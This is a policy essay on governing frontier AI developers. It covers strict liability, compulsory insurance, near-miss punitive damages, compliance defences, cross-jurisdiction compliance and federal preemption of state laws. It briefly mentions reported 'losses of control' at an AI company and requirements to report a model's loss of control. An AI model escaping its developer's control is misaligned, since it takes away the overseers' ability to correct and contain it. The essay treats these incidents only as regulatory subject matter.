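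Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, doubts that lawsuits are a good way to govern AI. Judges and juries would make policy case by case, years after the event, and developers would often be held liable for misuse by strangers. Strict liability could also end most releases of powerful open-weight models, since the developer would remain liable for copies it can't monitor or recall. That may be the right result for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be out of proportion to the harm from a small model that helps criminals write slightly better scam emails.

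A sensible compromise would limit strict liability to frontier models and to the causes the state laws already list, and leave other harms to negligence law. But it would not solve the bankruptcy problem. In the pandemic example, the company would still expect to lose $20 million a year, so it would not buy the safeguard.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could close that gap. Suppose the law required the company to buy $80 billion of cover on top of its $20 billion in assets. The insurer would expect to pay out $80 million a year on average and would charge at least that much. If the $30 million safeguard eliminated the risk, the insurer could drop the charge, so buying the safeguard would save the company money. The families would also receive the full $100 billion. Weil supports compulsory insurance for these reasons.

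The scholars' draft only encourages developers to buy insurance. An insurer could inspect the developer's safety measures if the contract allowed it, recommend improvements, and raise the premium or cancel the policy if the developer failed to meet its safety responsibilities. Injured people could claim directly from the insurer. An American insurer could ask for the same rights in an ordinary contract, and could use Illinois's audit findings to set the premium.

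Insurers may not want to cover these risks, however. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Insurers have no past pandemics caused by AI from which to estimate the risk. A flaw in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

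The insurance system for American nuclear power offers a partial solution, and the researcher Cristian Trout has recommended it as a model for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, bringing the total to about $16 billion. A similar fund for frontier developers would give each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But a fund of the same size would cover only a sixth of the losses in the pandemic example, and the handful of frontier developers might not be able to contribute much if the accident had also ruined their business.

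Compulsory insurance reduces safety if the insurer prices it badly. A company that pays the same premium with or without a safeguard has even less reason to buy the safeguard than an uninsured company, because the insurer covers losses that the company would otherwise pay from its own assets. The requirement would therefore work best alongside reliable outside testing, so that insurers can base the premium on the model's actual risk.

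### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophes before they happen. Suppose one kind of control failure causes $5 million of damage 999 times out of 1,000 and a $100 billion disaster once. The company can pay only $20 billion after the disaster, which leaves $80 billion unpaid, or about $80 million for each of the 999 smaller cases. If a court adds this amount to the ordinary $5 million in each smaller case, the company pays for the otherwise unpaid damage while it is still solvent.

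Current American law makes such punitive damages difficult to win. California, for example, allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Weil wants courts to award them even without malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and here they would be 16 times the compensation. The scholars' draft is closer to existing law, since it allows punitive damages only when a company knew of a significant danger and failed to act, and the circumstances were serious.

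The amount would also depend on a guess about how often such failures lead to disaster. If one in 100 does, the extra award is about $800 million, and if one in 10,000 does, it is $8 million. No jury could confidently choose between these figures. Also, nobody can sue unless someone has suffered a loss. Hugging Face could perhaps sue over the attack in July 2026, but most of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI has reportedly admitted may have harmed nobody outside the company. A developer that faced huge damages over a minor incident would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it, which conflicts with the case for reporting near misses.

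A legislature could make the idea more practical by setting multiples in advance, perhaps triple damages for a serious loss of control, and reducing them for companies that report promptly.

### Compliance as a defence

Some proposals would reward careful companies by protecting them from lawsuits. Ball suggests that government-approved private bodies should certify frontier developers, and that certified developers should in return be protected from some claims over their customers' misuse. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a legal defence in injury cases. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal proposal of 2025, would shield developers from some suits over AI errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish specified information about the models.

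If taking the required precautions gave a company a full defence, it would know how to avoid ruin, so it could plan and get insurance. It would also have a reason to seek certification. But the defence would remove its legal incentive to take further precautions, even when it learned of a new danger. The families of the dead would also bear the loss, although the company may have profited from the model. Weil's strict liability rules out this defence, because the company must pay even when it was not at fault.

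The EU takes Code of Practice commitments into account when it sets fines, and the scholars' draft would allow lower administrative and criminal penalties for a company with an effective compliance system. Neither rule removes the duty to compensate people who are harmed. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence, but not proof, that a company took care.

A compliance defence should be only as strong as the safety review behind it. Federal law protects makers of the highest-risk medical devices from many state injury claims, but only after the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed each device's safety and effectiveness. A developer that wrote its own framework and chose its own tester has passed a much weaker review. For now, its compliance should count in its favour before a jury but not end the case. A state that later tests models against a minimum standard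 could reasonably offer more protection, as long as developers lose it when they hide a danger or ignore a new one.

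## Which law applies when several do

A developer can comply with one of these laws and still break another, because each law sets its own reach and few depend on where the developer is based. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which includes selling access over the internet. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. South Korea's act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. China's Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is.

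According to Mondaq, the California, New York and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. That would include a Chinese company whose open-weight model a Californian downloads, although California would struggle to collect a fine if the company had no assets or customers in the United States. The US Constitution also limits how far one state can regulate conduct in another. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The ruling helps a state defend rules on what its residents can buy, but it helps California much less in regulating a company that trains a model in Texas and never offers it to Californians.

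### One model on three markets

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model launches it in September 2027 in the United States, the EU and China. (The leading American laboratories have not offered their chatbots in mainland China, so a real company in this position would more likely be Chinese.) It can reuse some of its paperwork:

| Document | Where the developer can use it | What it has to change |
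|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, New York and the EU; Illinois from 2028 | The AI Office gets the full version, and the states require a public one |
| System card | All three states | The EU model report uses the same results but needs the full reasoning |
| Results of tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control | All three states and the EU | Little, but they don't replace the Chinese tests |
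| Summary of training data | The EU, and California under a separate law, AB 2013 | The EU has its own template |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | All three states | Only the recipient |
| Incident report | All three states; the EU with additions | The EU Code requires a root-cause analysis and regular updates |
| Audit report | Required only in Illinois | Other regulators may accept it as evidence |
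| Registration statement | New York and Illinois, separately | Each state has its own form |
| Question-bank results and service filing | China only | Not reusable elsewhere |

A company subject to both the EU Code and state law would save work by writing its framework to the Code's standard first. A framework with measurable risk limits also meets a state's requirement to describe the company's thresholds, but a vague description that satisfies California would not satisfy the Code. The company should also keep its records for at least ten years, the EU's retention period according to CSIS. The other laws and bills that CSIS compares generally set the period at the model's life cycle plus five years, which could be longer than ten years if the model stays in use for a long time.

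China causes the most difficulty. To pass the tests there, the company will probably fine-tune a separate version that refuses forbidden political questions. California's definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to a third party and doesn't mention where that party is, so the company may owe California a transparency report on a version that isn't available there. Sharing evidence may be even harder. China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office demands the logs of an incident and they are on a server in Shanghai, the company could need China's approval before handing them over.

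### How the state laws grew alike

The three American states are much easier to satisfy together. New York's original bill had very different definitions, duties and penalties from California's SB 53. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan in *The new frontier*, legislators introduced an amendment in January 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, and the amendment was law by March. The paper calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports and did not adopt California's whistleblower rules.

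Illinois then took its basic structure from California, adopted a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, and added the compulsory audit.

CSIS doubts that the wider resemblance between American and European rules comes from the EU exporting its law. The compute threshold, for instance, dates from President Biden's 2023 order. CSIS points instead to the small number of people involved. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and the California report that preceded SB 53. State legislators coordinated their bills, and the same few companies lobbied on all of them.

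This has made compliance cheaper, but it has also spread mistakes. All three states, for example, ignore stolen weights until somebody gets hurt.

### One company document for several states

Companies have started to write single documents for all three laws. The clearest example is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. According to Mondaq, OpenAI wrote in its endorsement of the bill that the three states "are beginning to create a de facto national framework". Mondaq itself advises developers to run one compliance programme for all three. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. European rules also fit this approach fairly well. CSIS cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which found that companies' published frameworks aligned substantially with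 the Code.

If OpenAI skipped a test it had promised in a shared framework, the attorneys general of California and New York could each seek a penalty for the same lapse, and Illinois could join them from 2028. The combined maximum for a first violation in the three states would be $3 million, which is still trivial for a company of that size. But three offices are more likely than one to notice the lapse, and any of them could use the others' findings.

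### When one regime accepts another

A developer that writes one document for several regulators still answers to each of them. Under mutual recognition, which is rare among these laws, one regulator accepts compliance with another's rules as sufficient.

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats the developer as compliant for as long as it does so. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law, so the state can still seek a penalty.

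Under the clause, California could stop receiving reports, because the federal rule need not require developers to tell the state anything. An agreement for the federal government to forward reports to California the same day would fix this. The clause also covers only federal rules, so a developer that files a much longer report under the EU Code still has to file California's short one.

The AI Act gives no equivalent credit for complying with an American state law. It mainly reduces duplication within the EU, because the AI Office supervises these models for all 27 member states. Regulators can give developers some of the benefit of recognition without a treaty by accepting the same test. If California, New York and the AI Office all trusted one laboratory's virus experiment, the developer could pay for it once, and each regulator could still decide whether an 18% success rate was acceptable.

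### Federal attempts to displace state law

The Trump administration and many in the industry would rather Congress replaced the state laws than coordinated them. Attempts to do this, known as preemption, have so far failed in Congress. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. That November, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill instead (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that this also failed, and that by March 2026 Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a children's online safety package.

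President Trump had meanwhile acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Under the order, the attorney general had to form a team, the AI Litigation Task Force, with no other job than contesting the states' AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered "onerous", and states with such laws became ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In May, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described Commerce's list and two related agency projects as stalled.

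On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress four pages of legislative recommendations. The administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). States would keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children and consumers, and would still control their own use of AI. The recommendations have no legal force. A bill based on them would need Democratic votes in the Senate (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

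The administration has had more success with political pressure. In February 2026 it wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, so the same pressure may not work again.

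### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law. The clause covers the Constitution, treaties, and laws made under the Constitution, in practice mostly acts of Congress. An executive order tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. If Congress has given them no power to cancel a state's AI law, the president can't create that power by signing an order.

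The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the president to override the state's rules.

Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law through regulations, but only on subjects that Congress has put under their authority. This limit weakens a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency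 Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Policy statements also do not bind courts.

The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law already violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It might argue, for example, that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak against their will. In the best-known test so far, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have hastened the replacement, although the state had already postponed the act once. Colorado's act mainly concerned decisions such as hiring and lending, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the frontier laws would survive in court.

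California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was pending in December 2026, relies on general laws. Every major preemption proposal so far would leave such laws in place.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The June 2026 discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. DLA Piper judged in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could preempt all three frontier laws. At the December panel that Keith covered, Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection fits the draft, but the bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter because Section 9, as introduced in July, has no end date.

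A clause in the proposed federal act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. "New" could mean duties that a state adopts after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive, or duties beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently intended the wider meaning, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But a court would start from the act's text, so Congress should specify there which meaning it intends.

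For developers above the threshold, the federal rules would be stricter than the state ones in several ways:

- A developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.
- A company that earned $300 million last year would count as a large developer if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. The state laws would leave it in the lighter tier.
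- Every large developer would need an annual audit, which only Illinois now requires.
- Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. California's cap is also $1 million per violation, but SB 53 doesn't say that each day counts as a new one.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties, but they would have to wait if the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violation.

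The clause causes problems where it displaces state law without replacing it. Section 9 protects the developer of any AI model, while the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state therefore couldn't require the maker of a small, specialised virus model to disclose its catastrophic risks, and the federal act wouldn't require it either. Newsom worried about this kind of model when he vetoed SB 1047.

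Developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but the ban on state rules has no such delay. For most of that year, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules while no federal ones applied.

Whistleblower protections and California's proposed shutdown power are both outside the three areas. The section that makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only lawful route binds federal officials and does not mention governors. A developer could still argue in court that a state shutdown order interferes with the federal scheme, but the text doesn't clearly forbid such an order.

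### After the November elections

Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace this ceiling with a minimum standard. Federal law would override weaker state laws but allow more protective ones. If the final bill required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but the state could still adopt the 48-hour deadline in its November recommendations.

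Judging which law is more protective will often be harder than comparing two deadlines. Suppose the federal law requires a confidential audit every six months, while a state requires a public one every year. The federal audit would find problems sooner, but the state audit would let outsiders check the auditor's work. Unless Congress specifies who decides and whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, companies and states will argue about it in court.

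The elections made a federal floor much more likely than a ceiling. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, normally 290 and 67 votes, which the Democrats don't have. In September, Obernolte hoped a combined package would come before the full House in December, according to Saxena, but it is still being revised and is unlikely to get that far before this Congress ends.

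State legislatures may well move first. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the state laws differ. He also argues, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

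### One national rule or many state ones?

Supporters of a single rule often begin with cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. It is therefore poor evidence of how much would be saved by preempting three nearly identical laws that apply to a handful of companies.

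If each additional state's copy of SB 53 costs a developer $2 million a year in staff and filings, three copies cost $6 million, or 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $2 billion. Fifty would cost $100 million, or 5%, which is a serious burden. Fifty different laws would cost even more, and some pending bills differ from SB 53. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would use development costs instead of a compute threshold and would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. The cost argument is weak today but would become much stronger if many states departed from SB 53 as the Michigan bill does.

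National security is a better reason for federal rules. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy. A state can't share classified findings about a virus with a developer or negotiate an incident channel with China. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This supports a strong federal law, but it doesn't require forbidding states to go further. Air pollution also crosses state lines, and federal law still lets states set stricter limits for most factories.

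Representative Erin Houchin warns that the United States could fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. Current state laws mostly require documents that leading developers already produce, so they seem unlikely to erase the US lead. Her argument deserves more weight when applied to a state cap on automated AI research, which could slow companies down considerably.

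The usual argument for state laws is that states can experiment and Congress can copy what works. That has partly happened, since the FRONTIER Act uses California's compute threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. But it is hard to test frontier laws by comparing states. A developer that hires an auditor to satisfy Illinois will have the same controls for its customers in Texas, so comparing safety in the two states won't show whether audits work. States can still show that a rule is workable and what it costs to follow.

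The stronger argument for state laws is that they are the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers. None of the speakers at the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state legislators have been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled on technology. Freezing state laws before a federal regulator is working would remove the existing protection with only a promise of federal protection to replace it.

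Congress could preempt each state duty only once the matching federal duty is in force, and only for developers the federal duty covers. Those developers would then answer to a single set of federal rules, which would give them a reason to help the federal regulator start on time.
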